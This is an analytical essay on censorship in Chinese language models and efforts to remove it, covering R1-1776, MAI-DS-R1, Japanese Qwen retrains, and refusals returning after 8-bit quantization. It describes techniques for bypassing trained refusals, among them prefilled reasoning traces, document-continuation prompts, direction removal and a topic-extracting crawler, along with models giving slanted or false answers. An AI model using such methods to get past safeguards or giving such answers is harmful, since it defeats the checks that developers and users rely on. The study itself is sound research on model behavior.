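| Method | Honesty score, Qwen3-32B | Answers with a falsehood, Qwen3-32B | Honesty score, Qwen3-VL-8B | Answers with a falsehood, Qwen3-VL-8B |
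|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 36.6% | 17.2 | 45.4% |
| Direction removal | 55.2 | 23.4% | 26.1 | 57.8% |
| Steering | 59.5 | 24.8% | 25.9 | 46.4% |
| Honesty fine-tuning | 52.0 | 32.9% | 40.2 | 37.0% |
| Best prompting method | 66.1 | 20.7% | 34.8 | 29.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, for reference | 94.0 | 3.9% | 94.0 | 3.9% |

Honesty fine-tuning more than doubled the smaller model's score. The effect was even clearer when the researchers pooled the 10 answers to each question and counted a fact as known if the model stated it more often than it contradicted it. By this measure, the share of reference facts the smaller model knew rose from 26.5 to 73.2 percent, and Qwen3-32B's share rose from 68.8 to 77.3 percent. The training data did not contain these facts, so the smaller model must have already known them. This is the best evidence that a small retrain can reveal what a censored model already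 knows about China.

No method removed all the falsehoods. After honesty fine-tuning, the smaller model still contradicted 20.2 percent of the facts more often than it stated them, and more than a third of its answers contained a falsehood. Direction removal cut its refusals from 17.6 to 0.6 percent, but the share of answers with a falsehood rose by 12 points. Lin had found the same pattern in Qwen2, which gave the official account once its refusals were removed. Refusals are therefore easier to remove than slant, even within one model, so "shallow" is too broad a description of the controls as a whole.

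Much of the slant in Qwen3-32B evidently comes after the opening words of an answer. The researchers had the model continue from an opening that restated the question as the start of an answer. If the control lay mainly in the first few tokens, the model should then have given the facts. But its honesty score rose only to 53.4, and 29 percent of the answers still contained a falsehood.

The reason honesty training works is less clear. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, also made the models more truthful, but the benefit disappeared when Casademunt and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrite the answers. This suggests that further training alone is not enough to weaken the controls. The researchers think the original answers may have moved the models toward non-Chinese values. These comparisons used only the 10 tuning questions, so they are weak evidence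 either way.

This makes it harder to tell why a retrain like Perplexity's worked. Some of the improvement might come from the political content of the 40,000 examples, and some from training on any candid answers in a different model's style. To measure how much, Perplexity could have trained a second copy of R1 on 40,000 ordinary questions as a control, but it has reported no such test.

### Larger models and changes that leave the weights alone

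Casademunt and colleagues also tested three much larger models: DeepSeek-R1-0528 (an updated version of R1), Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B and MiniMax-M2.5. These were too large for them to fine-tune or steer, so they used only the two prompting methods that had worked best on the smaller models. One starts the conversation with questions on other subjects and truthful answers to them. The other drops the chat format and presents the question as part of a document for the model to continue.

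R1-0528 began with the lowest honesty score of the three, at 15.3, and the two methods raised it to 76.9 and 82.6. With the earlier questions in place, its pooled answers covered 92 percent of the reference facts, up from 26.1 percent. Qwen3.5-397B's honesty score rose from 27.1 to between 50.5 and 75.6, and its coverage rose from 39.5 percent to as much as 80.5 percent, so its knowledge evidently survived Alibaba's training as well. MiniMax-M2.5 covered up to 91.7 percent of the facts.

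R1-0528 is a later version of R1, the model Perplexity retrained, but the two are closely related. If R1 knew roughly as much as R1-0528, Perplexity needed to teach it very little about the famous topics in this test. It could have needed to teach more about obscure subjects, because the reference facts all came from a general American model and GPT-5.2 was told to choose well-known aspects of each topic.

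These results also show the weakness in the argument from ease. In Vergara-Browne and colleagues' terms, the document method is a very short program, since its fixed text is under 1,000 characters, while Perplexity's 40,000 examples would fill many megabytes. If ease measured shallowness, R1-0528's controls would be almost as shallow as possible. Yet the method changes none of the weights, and the same model censors again in the next ordinary conversation. A short prompt shows that the model can produce the facts, but not how firmly the habit of withholding them is built in.

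Casademunt and colleagues suggest that their methods succeeded with the large models because censorship training may be relatively weak, or because such methods may work on current models whatever their developers trained them to withhold. The argument from ease requires the first explanation. Deciding between the two would require applying the same methods to a different trained behavior in the same models. Casademunt and colleagues did not make that comparison, and Perplexity has not published one for R1.

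## Completeness: how much of the control is gone

A cheap retrain can still leave much of the original control in place. Completeness is the share of the gap between the original model and an uncensored reference model that a retrain closes. If *x*ₒ is the original model's score on some measure of political control, *x*ᵣ the retrained model's score and *x*ᵤ the reference model's score, then

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{x_o - x_r}{x_o - x_u}$$

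Suppose a model refuses 80 percent of a set of questions before retraining and 20 percent afterwards, and the reference refuses 5 percent. Retraining has closed 60 points of the 75-point gap between the original model and the reference, so its completeness is 80 percent. A negative value would mean that the model refused more questions after retraining than before, and a value above 100 percent would mean that it refused fewer than the reference. The formula needs a reference because every developer's model declines some requests. Without one, a retrained model would get credit for answering questions that any careful developer would want refused.

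### One retrain, several scores

Completeness depends heavily on what the test counts. The formula gives these results for four models that developers or researchers have altered and tested:

| Altered model | Measure | Original | Altered | Reference | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1776 | Blocked prompts answered | 30.7% | 99.1% | 100% (assumed) | 99% |
| R1-1776 | Relevance of answers (0 to 4) | 1.68 | 2.76 | 4 (assumed) | 47% |
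| MAI-DS-R1 | Blocked prompts answered | 30.7% | 99.3% | 100% (assumed) | 99% |
| MAI-DS-R1 | Relevance of answers (0 to 4) | 1.68 | 3.62 | 4 (assumed) | 84% |
| ReAligned-Qwen3.5 | Biased responses | 84.2% | 4.1% | 3.1% (GPT-4o) | 99% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after direction removal | Refusals | 17.6% | 0.6% | 0% (assumed) | 97% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after direction removal | Answers with a falsehood | 45.4% | 57.8% | 3.9% (GPT-4.1-mini) | −30% |

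The figures for R1-1776 and MAI-DS-R1 come from Microsoft, which reports no scores for an uncensored model on this test, so the table uses a perfect score as the reference. A real uncensored model would probably score a little lower, so the percentages of the gap closed are probably slightly too low. R1-1776 closed nearly all of the gap in answering questions but less than half of the gap in giving relevant answers.

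The two rows for Qwen3-VL-8B, from Casademunt and colleagues' experiments, differ even more. Their average is about 34 percent, which reflects neither behavior, so refusals and slant need separate measurements.

Censorship also needs to be measured separately in each language. The non-profit SpeechMap put 50 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects to several Chinese models in English, Chinese and Finnish, and sorted the answers into complete, evasive and refused. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) reports the results for the questions asked in Chinese. DeepSeek-V3 gave complete answers to 52 percent of them, R1 to 30 percent and the later R1-0528 to 2 percent (one question). In English, R1-0528 was relatively open, slightly more so than R1. A company that decensored R1-0528 and tested it only in English could therefore miss most of the control.

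Finally, retraining may work only on the topics in its training data, so a test should include topics left out of that data, which may have little to do with China. In April 2026, CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories. On politically sensitive topics, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 repeated official Chinese positions in about one of every three answers and DeepSeek V3.2 in about one of every four, regardless of which country the question concerned. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi soon began discussing the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party.

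CEIAS also repeated its questions in Mandarin. On the ten worst topics, the share of answers in which material about China displaced the country asked about rose from 24 to 59 percent. The share rose from 8 to 62 percent for Z.ai's GLM-5 but stayed at about 14 percent for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. CEIAS sent all its questions through OpenRouter, where providers can add their own instructions to a model, so some of this behavior may come from those instructions rather than the model's weights.

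Questions about press freedom in Estonia or the treatment of minorities in Mongolia would make a good held-out test for R1-1776, because a list of topics that the Chinese government censors would probably not include them. The test requires that the original R1 censored its answers to such questions, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Relative Bias* (2025) compared R1 with other models on 100 sensitive questions about China and 100 about the United States, and R1 was more biased than the others only on the questions about China. But when China Media Project asked R1-0528 in Chinese about Donald Trump's grievances against Harvard University, the model replied that China does not comment on American domestic affairs.

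### Japanese models built on Qwen

The broadest comparison of retrained models with Chinese and Western ones comes from Japan, where companies have adapted Alibaba's Qwen models to write better Japanese. *Exporting Ideologies via AI* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) tested 25 open models. Seventeen were Chinese (nine Qwen, four Baichuan, two Aquila and two DeepSeek), four were Qwen models that three Japanese companies had retrained, and four were Meta's Llama models.

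The 300 questions came from a set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University published in August 2024 to help developers prepare for the official safety requirements. They covered subverting the state, harming its security or image, and separatism. Ito and Takaguchi asked every question in Chinese, told the models to answer in Chinese, and cut each answer off at 100 tokens. They then searched the 7,500 answers for certain phrases, counting words such as "sorry" or "cannot answer" as a refusal and openings such as "As an AI language model" as a reservation.

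The Chinese models refused or gave a reservation in 40.7 percent of their answers on average, the Japanese models in 11.7 percent and the Llama models in 5.8 percent. For the Japanese models as a group, completeness is therefore

$$\frac{40.7 - 11.7}{40.7 - 5.8} = \frac{29.0}{34.9} \approx 83\%$$

The four Japanese models in that average, which Ito and Takaguchi identify only as A to D, varied widely, scoring 0, 0, 11 and 35.7 percent. For model D, the formula gives 5.0/34.9, or about 14 percent, so a buyer who relied on the average could get a model that had kept most of its refusals.

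These percentages are only illustrative, because they compare each Japanese model with the average Chinese model rather than the Qwen model it came from. Ito and Takaguchi don't disclose which Qwen model each came from, but the nine Qwen models they tested ranged from 29.7 to 67.0 percent, so Model D's completeness depends heavily on the assumed starting point.

| Assumed starting point for model D | Refusals or reservations | Completeness |
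|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, the lowest of the nine | 29.7% | −25% |
| Average of all 17 Chinese models | 40.7% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 44.7% | 23% |
| Average of the nine Qwen models | 54.2% | 38% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B, the highest of the nine | 67.0% | 51% |

The reference is also uncertain. Three of the Llama models almost never refused, while Llama 2 13B refused 21.3 percent of the questions and so accounts for nearly all of the group's average. Its caution is understandable, since one question asks how to use false information and inflammatory rhetoric to win support for the Uyghur independence movement, which many developers would want a model to decline. If Llama 2 13B alone were the reference, the Japanese models' average completeness would be 149 percent, which would mean they had lost ordinary caution along with the political control.

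Counting keywords also misses state-aligned answers. Model D called the Uyghur independence movement "illegal, violent and destructive", and model C said Taiwan was an inseparable part of China, citing the Chinese constitution. Neither answer, as Ito and Takaguchi quote it, contains a phrase from their list. Judging these two models by their refusal rates therefore probably overstates how completely the control was removed. Models A and B look better, since a manual review of their answers also found much less political content.

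The questions leave out some of the most heavily censored subjects. None names Xi Jinping, Mao Zedong, the Tiananmen protests or Charter 08, so even models A and B might still refuse to discuss them.

### Training with another purpose

None of the four Japanese companies seems to have set out to remove censorship. All four models were further pretrained on Japanese text, but their refusal rates ranged from 0 to 35.7 percent, so this training alone can't explain why two of them stopped refusing. Ito and Takaguchi don't identify the cause.

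Perhaps the companies started from different kinds of model. Ito and Takaguchi list 19 Japanese models built on Chinese ones, but don't make clear for most of them whether the starting point was a finished assistant or a base model. If A and B came from base models, they had never been through the post-training in which Alibaba trains its models to refuse, and the Japanese companies had much less censorship to remove. Baichuan 7B, a Chinese model that nobody had retrained, also scored zero.

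Political slant has also remained after retraining meant to improve reasoning. In January 2025 the Californian company Bespoke Labs released Bespoke-Stratos-32B, trained on R1's outputs. China Media Project's *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (2025) describes the model's answers about Taiwan in Chinese and English, which recommended an open mind and respect for different perspectives, then declared that Taiwan was an integral part of Chinese territory.

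The American company Writer offers a more recent case. In August 2026 it published a report on Palmyra x6, which it made by retraining Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to use software tools and complete long tasks. Du, Kamble and colleagues (2026), in *Palmyra x6 Technical Report*, describe a small dataset, a single pass through it, and a penalty for drifting away from the original model. If *L* is the loss that training tries to reduce, then in simplified form

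$$L = L_{\text{examples}} + 0.1 \cdot D(\text{original} \,\|\, \text{retrained})$$

where *D* measures how far the retrained model's word probabilities have moved from the original's. A penalty of this kind protects the original model's skills, and it should tend to protect its political controls too. Du and colleagues expect it to limit changes in refusals. On a benchmark of dangerous requests, Palmyra without its added instructions was about as safe as GLM-5.2, scoring 55.4 against 58.4.

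Palmyra nevertheless criticizes political leaders in English and answers sensitive prompts that DeepSeek V4 refuses. It may have inherited this openness, since CEIAS found that the related GLM-5 was mostly open in English and much less so in Mandarin. Du and colleagues found that Palmyra's behavior on sensitive Chinese topics varied across the five languages they tested, but they give no figures, so it is unknown how much of the control is gone.

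Training aimed at censorship has reduced refusals more reliably than training on Japanese text. Perplexity, Microsoft and Lazarus AI each report closing about 99 percent of the gap on their own tests, while the Japanese results range from almost none of it to all of it. But if models A and B started as assistants that refused, ordinary Japanese text was enough to end their refusals. In that case, a refusal rate of zero would be weak evidence that Perplexity's political examples did anything other training could not.

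### Independent tests of R1-1776 and MAI-DS-R1

Naseh and colleagues ran the one large outside test of R1-1776. The model gave no refusals or template answers to their English questions, so by that measure the censorship was completely removed.

Naseh and colleagues also tried to measure bias by comparing answers with those of OpenAI's o3-mini-high, which they treated as relatively unbiased on China. For each question, GPT-4.1 chose whether R1-1776 or the original R1, which they had induced to reason, came closer to o3-mini-high's answer. It chose R1-1776 only 30 percent of the time, and the researchers suggest that the retrained model may still be biased. But this test shows only which answer was closer, not why. R1-1776's answers could have been further from o3-mini-high's because they kept some of Beijing's framing, because they were harsher on Beijing, or because they contained mistakes,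 as its answer about Qin Yongmin did.

Outside evidence on the model's Chinese answers is much less favorable. China Media Project tested the free version that Perplexity hosted and found that the English answers had more nuance but the Chinese answers were "largely unaltered". In Chinese, the model answered that Taiwan "has been an inalienable part of China since ancient times". On Xinjiang, it praised the Chinese government and dismissed reports of abuses as false accusations by foreign forces. China Media Project's *DeepSeek's Democratic Deficit* (2025) repeats the conclusion three months later but calls the research preliminary. Neither article reports how many questions the testers asked.

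These results are hard to reconcile with Microsoft's multilingual test. If that test included Chinese and gave it an equal share of the prompts, its results imply that R1-1776 answered at least about 90 percent of the Chinese ones. Microsoft may have counted fluent state-aligned answers as uncensored. China Media Project may also have happened to test a few topics on which censorship is unusually hard to remove, since Taiwan and Xinjiang are among the most tightly controlled. A count of slanted answers in Chinese would resolve the discrepancy, but no outside group appears to have published one.

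There also appears to be no outside test of R1-1776 on topics that Perplexity left out of the training data. Such a test is difficult because Perplexity has not published its topic list, although a program can search for refused topics without the list, as researchers have done with the smaller version of R1-1776. No independent test of MAI-DS-R1 seems to be available, whether for slant, answers in Chinese or held-out topics.

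A small, easy test would be to ask a retrained version of R1 Ko's ten questions about Taiwan. R1 failed all ten in both Chinese and English, so any question the retrained version passed would be a gain.

### Removing a political line or replacing it

Critics of R1-1776 say Perplexity exchanged one political line for another. *DeepSeek and R1-1776, Censorship as the New Currency*, a blog post from the week of the release, argues that the model "replaces one form of censorship with another" and treats the name 1776 as a political symbol. In a post titled *severe ethical red flags* on the model's download page, alan12321 accuses Perplexity of training on "unverified anti-China narratives" and calls for an outside audit. Another user replied that the complaint gave no examples.

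A better argument than either of these is based on how Perplexity built the model. A single government censors all of the roughly 300 topics it used. If an American model wrote the undisclosed answers, R1-1776 may also have picked up that model's politics, and American models are not politically neutral. According to Fortune, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, found that models from four big American developers were more than twice as likely as usual to refuse to criticize a government if it restricts political speech. The Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) warns that products built on such models could spread those restrictions without their makers knowing.

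In another adaptation of R1, new political restrictions apparently replaced the Chinese ones. China Media Project reports that the Indian company Ola seems to have adapted R1 soon after its release. Ola's version answered questions about China that the original avoids, but it refused to discuss criticism of India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, saying the topic was beyond its abilities. This model would have scored high on a test limited to Chinese topics. China Media Project does not establish whether Ola retrained the model or put a filter around it.

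But stating a fact that a model used to withhold does not in itself amount to taking a political line. An answer can state that Chinese troops killed protesters in 1989 and also report how the government justifies its actions, which gives the user more information without taking any away. If *Relative Bias* is right that R1 treated American topics much as other models do, then R1 needed less correction on those topics, and training only on Chinese topics addressed the problem where it existed. An error like the one about Qin Yongmin, which exaggerated a dissident's role in 1989, would support the critics only if such errors usually favored the same side.

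Most existing tests can't settle the dispute because they count only answers that favor Beijing, so a model biased against Beijing gets a perfect score. A two-sided scale could detect that bias. On such a scale, +1 could mean full agreement with the Chinese government's account, −1 an equally strong slant against it, and 0 an answer that follows the evidence. If the original model scores +0.6 and a retrained version scores +0.06, completeness is 90 percent. If the retrained version scores −0.3, completeness is 150 percent, because retraining has replaced the slant toward the government's account with a slant against it.

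Completeness should be measured against documented facts rather than another company's model. Fortune reports that researchers found GPT-4o and Claude Opus more favorable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Using such a model as the reference makes a retrain look more complete than it is. For instance, if retraining cut slanted answers in Chinese from 90 to 30 percent and the reference model gave 20 percent, completeness would be 86 percent. Measured against a standard of no slanted answers, it would be 67 percent.

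Paired questions avoid much of this difficulty. Du and colleagues wrote 556 pairs of prompts on the same topic that differ only in the political side or group of people. Two judge models scored the answers without being told which model wrote them. In English, Palmyra answered both sides about equally well, but so did every other model compared, including GLM-5.2. The pairs would have to concern Chinese politics to show anything about decensoring.

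For R1-1776, one pair of questions could be about a documented abuse by the Chinese government and a similar one by the American government. Another pair could be requests for the best case for Beijing's position on Taiwan and for Taipei's. Some pairs should contain false accusations, and others should have true answers that reflect well on the government in question. If Perplexity only removed a political line, R1-1776 should be about equally accurate on both halves of each pair, in both Chinese and English. If it accepts false accusations against Beijing but rejects them against Washington, or leaves out facts that favor Beijing, the critics are right. The original R1 should take the same test, because Perplexity's training can only explain differences between the two models.

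## Refusals that returned when R1-1776 was compressed

The completeness scores for R1-1776 apply to the model Perplexity released, which stores each weight in 16 bits. Many people instead run a compressed copy, because 8-bit weights take half the memory. In 2025 Can Rager, Chris Wendler and colleagues found that an 8-bit copy of R1-1776 again refused questions about Chinese politics. The retraining had therefore left some of the original censorship in the weights, and a change unrelated to politics could bring it back.

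*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* examined the smaller, Llama-based R1-1776 with 70 billion weights, not the 671-billion-weight model that made the news. The difference is easy to miss in a forum post, *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing*, which describes the affected model only as a fine-tune of R1. One reply suggests that the cause lies in how DeepSeek trained the large model.

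### How a model can name its own forbidden topics

The method grew out of an experiment that the Bau Lab published in January 2025. The researchers began R1's reasoning with a statement that it had to avoid certain points, then let the model list them. In English, the list had seven subjects, including the Tiananmen protests, Falun Gong and independence for Taiwan. In Chinese, the list was broader and covered any misconduct by the government or the Communist Party. The lab cautioned that it did not yet understand how such lists relate to the model's behavior. A model trained on text about Chinese censorship could write a convincing list and still answer questions about every subject on it.

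Rager and colleagues turned the experiment into an automatic search, which they call a crawler, and added a check on every topic. The search starts from the phrase "a sensitive topic". The researchers ask the model about it and write the opening words of its trace, such as a claim to remember the full list of forbidden topics, so that the model continues with a list. A program translates Chinese entries into English, discards near duplicates and keeps at most 10 new topics per round.

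The model then writes six requests for help with each new topic and tries to answer them as ordinary questions, without being given the opening words of its reply. If it refuses at least three of the six, the topic counts as forbidden and becomes a starting point for another round. This threshold filters out most topics that the model refuses only occasionally. If a model refuses requests on a topic 10 percent of the time, the chance of three or more refusals in six independent attempts is about 1.6 percent. At a refusal rate of 50 percent, the chance is about 66 percent, so the crawler will miss some topics that the model often refuses.

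The researchers tested how much the crawler finds on Tulu-3-8B, a model whose forbidden topics are public. Its published safety data cover 36 topics. According to the paper's abstract, the crawler found 31 of them within 1,000 prompts, although the detailed results add up to 30. Asking Tulu-3 what it refuses uncovered 28 with fewer prompts, so the crawler had little advantage on this model.

The crawler's advantage over direct questions was much larger on DeepSeek's distilled Llama. The researchers sorted the refused topics into groups, 12 of which were politically sensitive in China. Direct questions uncovered refusals in only 1 of these, while the crawler found them in 11.

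A fixed test can find refusals only on subjects its writers thought of. The crawler takes its subjects from the model, so it does not depend on Perplexity's unpublished list of 300 topics. The subjects it drew from the 8-bit R1-1776 included predictable ones, such as Tiananmen Square and human rights in Xinjiang, but also the purged politician Bo Xilai and unequal development between regions. Another was anything that could undermine "the core values of socialism", which closely matches the wording of China's rules for AI services.

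Rager and colleagues note on the project's website that the crawler finds only topics the model can put into words, and that it can't show whether a developer trained a refusal on purpose. It also misses slanted answers. When DeepSeek's distilled model answered a question about Taiwan by calling it an inalienable part of China, the crawler would have recorded a normal reply.

### Empty traces and refusals

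The crawl of DeepSeek's distilled Llama also supplied the 300 responses in which an empty reasoning trace came with nearly every refusal but also with many answers. The researchers balanced this sample between refusals and answers. If they split it evenly, their percentages imply the following counts:

| | Empty trace | Written trace |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 144 | 6 |
| Answers | 96 | 54 |

In this sample, the probability of a refusal is 50 percent overall, 60 percent when the trace is empty, and 10 percent when there is a written trace. A written trace is therefore more informative than an empty one.

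Forcing an empty trace on 100 harmless questions led to only three refusals, one of them to a question about types of tea. The researchers still argue that the empty trace has some causal effect, because it changed how strongly the model favored "Sorry" over "Okay" as the first word of its answer. The difference between the scores of the two words was 3.43 times as large after an empty trace as after a normal one.

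That ratio is hard to interpret because the paper does not give the two differences used to calculate it. The model probably favors "Okay" on harmless questions. If it did so in both conditions, a difference 3.43 times as large would make a refusal less likely.

The three refusals in 100 are the clearer result. DeepSeek's training apparently taught the model to skip its reasoning and to refuse, without making the refusal depend on the skipped reasoning. Still, if a retrained model starts to produce empty reasoning traces and refusals together on Chinese politics, its original behavior has probably returned, because a new form of caution would be unlikely to produce the same combination.

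### What the compressed model refused

The 8-bit R1-1776 refused topics in 10 of the 12 political categories, including human rights, state secrets and China's political system.

| Model | Political groups with refusals (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama-3.3-70B | 0 |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 |
| DeepSeek's distilled Llama | 11 |
| Perplexity's R1-1776-70B at 8 bits | 10 |

Llama is the most useful comparison because the paper's appendix lists its topics as coming from an 8-bit copy too. Rounding a Llama model does not by itself seem to produce refusals about Chinese politics, so R1-1776's refusals must have come from DeepSeek's training, and Perplexity's retraining must have left enough of that training in place for rounding to bring them out.

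The researchers compared the 8-bit copy with the 16-bit original less thoroughly. They ran 50 prompts from the 8-bit crawl on the 16-bit model and report "dramatically different responses" in both English and Chinese. They don't say how many prompts the 16-bit model refused, but they call it robust to censorship, which suggests few or none. The choice of prompts exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because a model can refuse a question once and answer it the next time. Prompts that the 8-bit copy had already refused would therefore produce fewer refusals on a second try with either version.

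The published example, however, clearly shows the return of DeepSeek's old pattern, an empty trace followed by a refusal. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 8-bit copy ends its trace immediately and apologizes that it can't answer. The 16-bit model uses its trace to plan an answer covering the protests and the crackdown, then describes them.

The compressed model's refusals differed from those of DeepSeek's model. It answered questions in 6 groups where DeepSeek's model refused. These included protests and subversive content, as well as nonpolitical topics such as drug use and academic dishonesty. It also refused topics related to COVID-19, which DeepSeek's model did not. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because each crawl depends on which topics the model happens to generate. The differences fit a partial return of the old behavior better than a complete one.

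The researchers also saw similar refusals in Perplexity's own service for developers, and a Perplexity engineer confirmed that the service ran a quantized version. Perplexity had evaluated only the unquantized version during development. The company had fixed the fault by April 8, 2025. The paper does not specify whether the service ran the model with 70 billion weights or the one with 671 billion, so it is unclear whether the larger model was ever affected.

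Perplexity could have caught this fault without a crawler, because Tiananmen Square is an obvious topic to test. Running the company's own set of more than 1,000 examples on the compressed model would probably have exposed the problem.

The fault may also help explain the conflicting results on R1-1776's answers in Chinese. China Media Project published its test of Perplexity's free version on March 4, 2025, five weeks before Perplexity is known to have fixed its service. If the free version was also quantized, compression could partly explain why the Chinese answers had barely changed. But this explanation does not fit perfectly, because the answers that China Media Project quotes are slanted rather than refused. Its testers also found an improvement in English, whereas the 8-bit model crawled by Rager and colleagues refused in English too.

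### Whether rounding erased the retraining

A reply to the forum post offers a simple explanation. If Perplexity's changes to the weights were small compared with the gaps between 8-bit values, rounding would undo them and restore the censored model. Quantization replaces each weight *w* with the nearest multiple of a step Δ:

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}-1}$$

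Here *N* is the number of bits, and the maximum is the largest weight in the group that shares the step. If that weight is 0.5, the 8-bit step is 0.5/127, or about 0.004.

Suppose retraining raised another weight in the group by 0.0005, about an eighth of the 0.004 step. Rounding erases this change unless the weight started close enough to a rounding boundary to cross it. If the original weights are spread evenly between boundaries, about 13 percent of them cross, and each of those moves by a full step, about eight times the original change. The average change after rounding is therefore 13 percent of 0.004, or still about 0.0005.

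So rounding preserves the average change but adds noise to it. In a row of 4,096 weights that all received this change, about 520 would move up one step, give or take 21, so the row's total change would be accurate to about 4 percent. Only much smaller changes are at real risk of being lost. If retraining had raised each weight by 0.000001, rounding would move about one weight in the row, and whether any of the change survived would depend on chance.

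Rounding can restore the original weights exactly only if they already sit on the grid of rounded values. Each weight then starts in the middle of its rounding interval, so rounding undoes any change smaller than half a step.

The large R1 comes close to meeting this condition. DeepSeek trained it in an 8-bit floating-point format, as another reply to the post points out, while Perplexity released its retrained version at 16 bits. In DeepSeek's format, the next values above 1 are 1.125 and 1.25. If retraining moved a weight from 1.125 to 1.15, converting the model back to that format with the same scaling would restore 1.125. If Perplexity's service had run the large model this way, the conversion could have undone part of the retraining exactly.

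This explanation does not work for the model the researchers crawled. DeepSeek released its distilled Llama at 16 bits, so there were no original 8-bit values for rounding to restore. Rounding could still have erased some of Perplexity's changes, but only if they were very small.

### Unlearning that rounding undoes

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found the same kind of failure in unlearning. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, they made models forget news articles and the Harry Potter books, then compressed the models. When the unlearning method also protected their other abilities, the models kept an average of 21 percent of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83 percent at 4 bits.

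Their tests at 8 bits are the most relevant to R1-1776. The scores below measure how closely a model's continuation of a Harry Potter passage matches the real text, where 100 is a perfect match. Gradient ascent is training that makes the text less likely, and negative preference optimization treats the text as a rejected answer.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
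| Gradient ascent, plus training on text to keep | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, kept close to the original's predictions | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Negative preference optimization, plus training on text to keep | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| Negative preference optimization, kept close to the original's predictions | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

Under three of the four methods, most of the text came back after rounding to 4 bits, but rounding to 8 bits had almost no effect under any of them. R1-1776's refusals returned at 8 bits, so the comparison people most often use to explain the episode makes it more puzzling.

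Zhang and colleagues attribute their 4-bit result to how little unlearning changes the weights. To avoid damaging the rest of the model, developers of unlearning methods use a very low learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights. In three standard tests the highest learning rate was 0.00001, compared with 0.00015 to 0.0003 for training Llama 3. As a result, most weights round to the same 4-bit value before and after unlearning.

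*QUAIL* (2026) found that more than 99.9 percent of weights had the same 4-bit value before and after standard unlearning. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) estimates that even a large training update changes each weight of an 8-billion-weight Llama model by about 0.000001, while neighboring 4-bit values are about 0.00084 apart. Such an update would change the 4-bit value of about 0.12 percent of weights, which roughly agrees with *QUAIL*'s finding. In a row of 4,096 weights, about five would change, give or take two, which is too few to preserve the update reliably.

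*QUAIL* treats any change of less than half a step as lost. This is strictly true only of weights that start in the middle of an interval, but it is a fair approximation when almost no weights move. Whether this approximation applies to R1-1776 depends on the learning rate, which Perplexity has not published. If the company used a typical fine-tuning rate, its changes to the weights were probably larger than those in unlearning and should have easily survived 8-bit rounding.

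The return of R1-1776's refusals is evidence that Perplexity's retraining was incomplete, but not that DeepSeek had made its controls unusually hard to remove. In the unlearning experiments, rounding also brought back passages of Harry Potter, though nobody had trained those models to retain the books. Many kinds of light training seem to leave a model's earlier behavior easy to recover.

### Whether noise was enough

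The forum poster guesses that the retraining taught the model a way of answering too brittle to survive rounding errors. If so, rounding could bring back the refusals by disturbing the new behavior, without restoring the old weights.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, develop this idea for unlearning. On the news articles, their unlearned models kept about 13 percent of the original knowledge at full precision and about 54 percent at 4 bits. They attribute the difference to the narrow range of weights within which the model forgets. If *L* is the loss that training reduces, *W* the weights and *ε* the rounding error, then

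$$L(W+\varepsilon) \approx L(W) + g^{\top}\varepsilon + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^{\top}H\varepsilon$$

where *g* is the slope of the loss at *W* and *H* is its curvature. Take a single weight at a point where the slope is zero, with a rounding error of 0.01. If the curvature is 100, the loss rises by 0.005, which is negligible. If the curvature is 10,000, it rises by 0.5, which could change the model's behavior noticeably.

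Wang and colleagues tested a remedy based on this account. During unlearning they simulated rounding on the most sensitive weights, so that the model had to learn a solution that still worked after rounding. With one unlearning method, compression had raised the score for forgotten knowledge from 28.9 to 50.1, but with the remedy the compressed model scored 28.3. This result supports their explanation. However, they also restricted training to a few layers, which may account for part of the improvement. Zhang and colleagues had some success with the opposite approach, raising the learning rate in selected parts of the model, so the size of the changes probably matters too.

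Rounding noise would have had to be large to make R1-1776 refuse again. Perplexity's censorship score for the smaller model was 0.2. If this means that the model answered 99.8 percent of the time, the odds in favor of answering were about 500 to 1. These odds depend on the numerical scores that the model computes for possible next words, and 500 to 1 corresponds to a score difference of ln 500, or about 6.2. Rounding would have to shift the difference by that much to make a refusal as likely as an answer. Because 0.2 is an average, the difference could be much smaller for some questions, but ordinary 8-bit noise seems unlikely to explain refusals on 10 groups of topics.

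The noise in this model may have been unusual. Qin (2024), in *The Uniqueness of LLaMA3-70B Series with Per-Channel Quantization*, found that most models lose less than 1 percent of their accuracy when their weights are rounded to 8 bits with one step size per row. Llama-3-70B and Llama-3.1-70B lost far more, and so did models that others had fine-tuned from Llama-3-70B.

The cause is a few very large weights in the early layers. In one part of the first layer, the largest weight is about 93, compared with 0.05 in the 8-billion-weight Llama 3. A row with such a weight has an 8-bit step of 93/127, or about 0.73, so every weight below about 0.37 becomes zero. Ordinary weights are too far from a rounding boundary for small changes to survive on average, so rounding erases both the weights and the changes retraining made to them.

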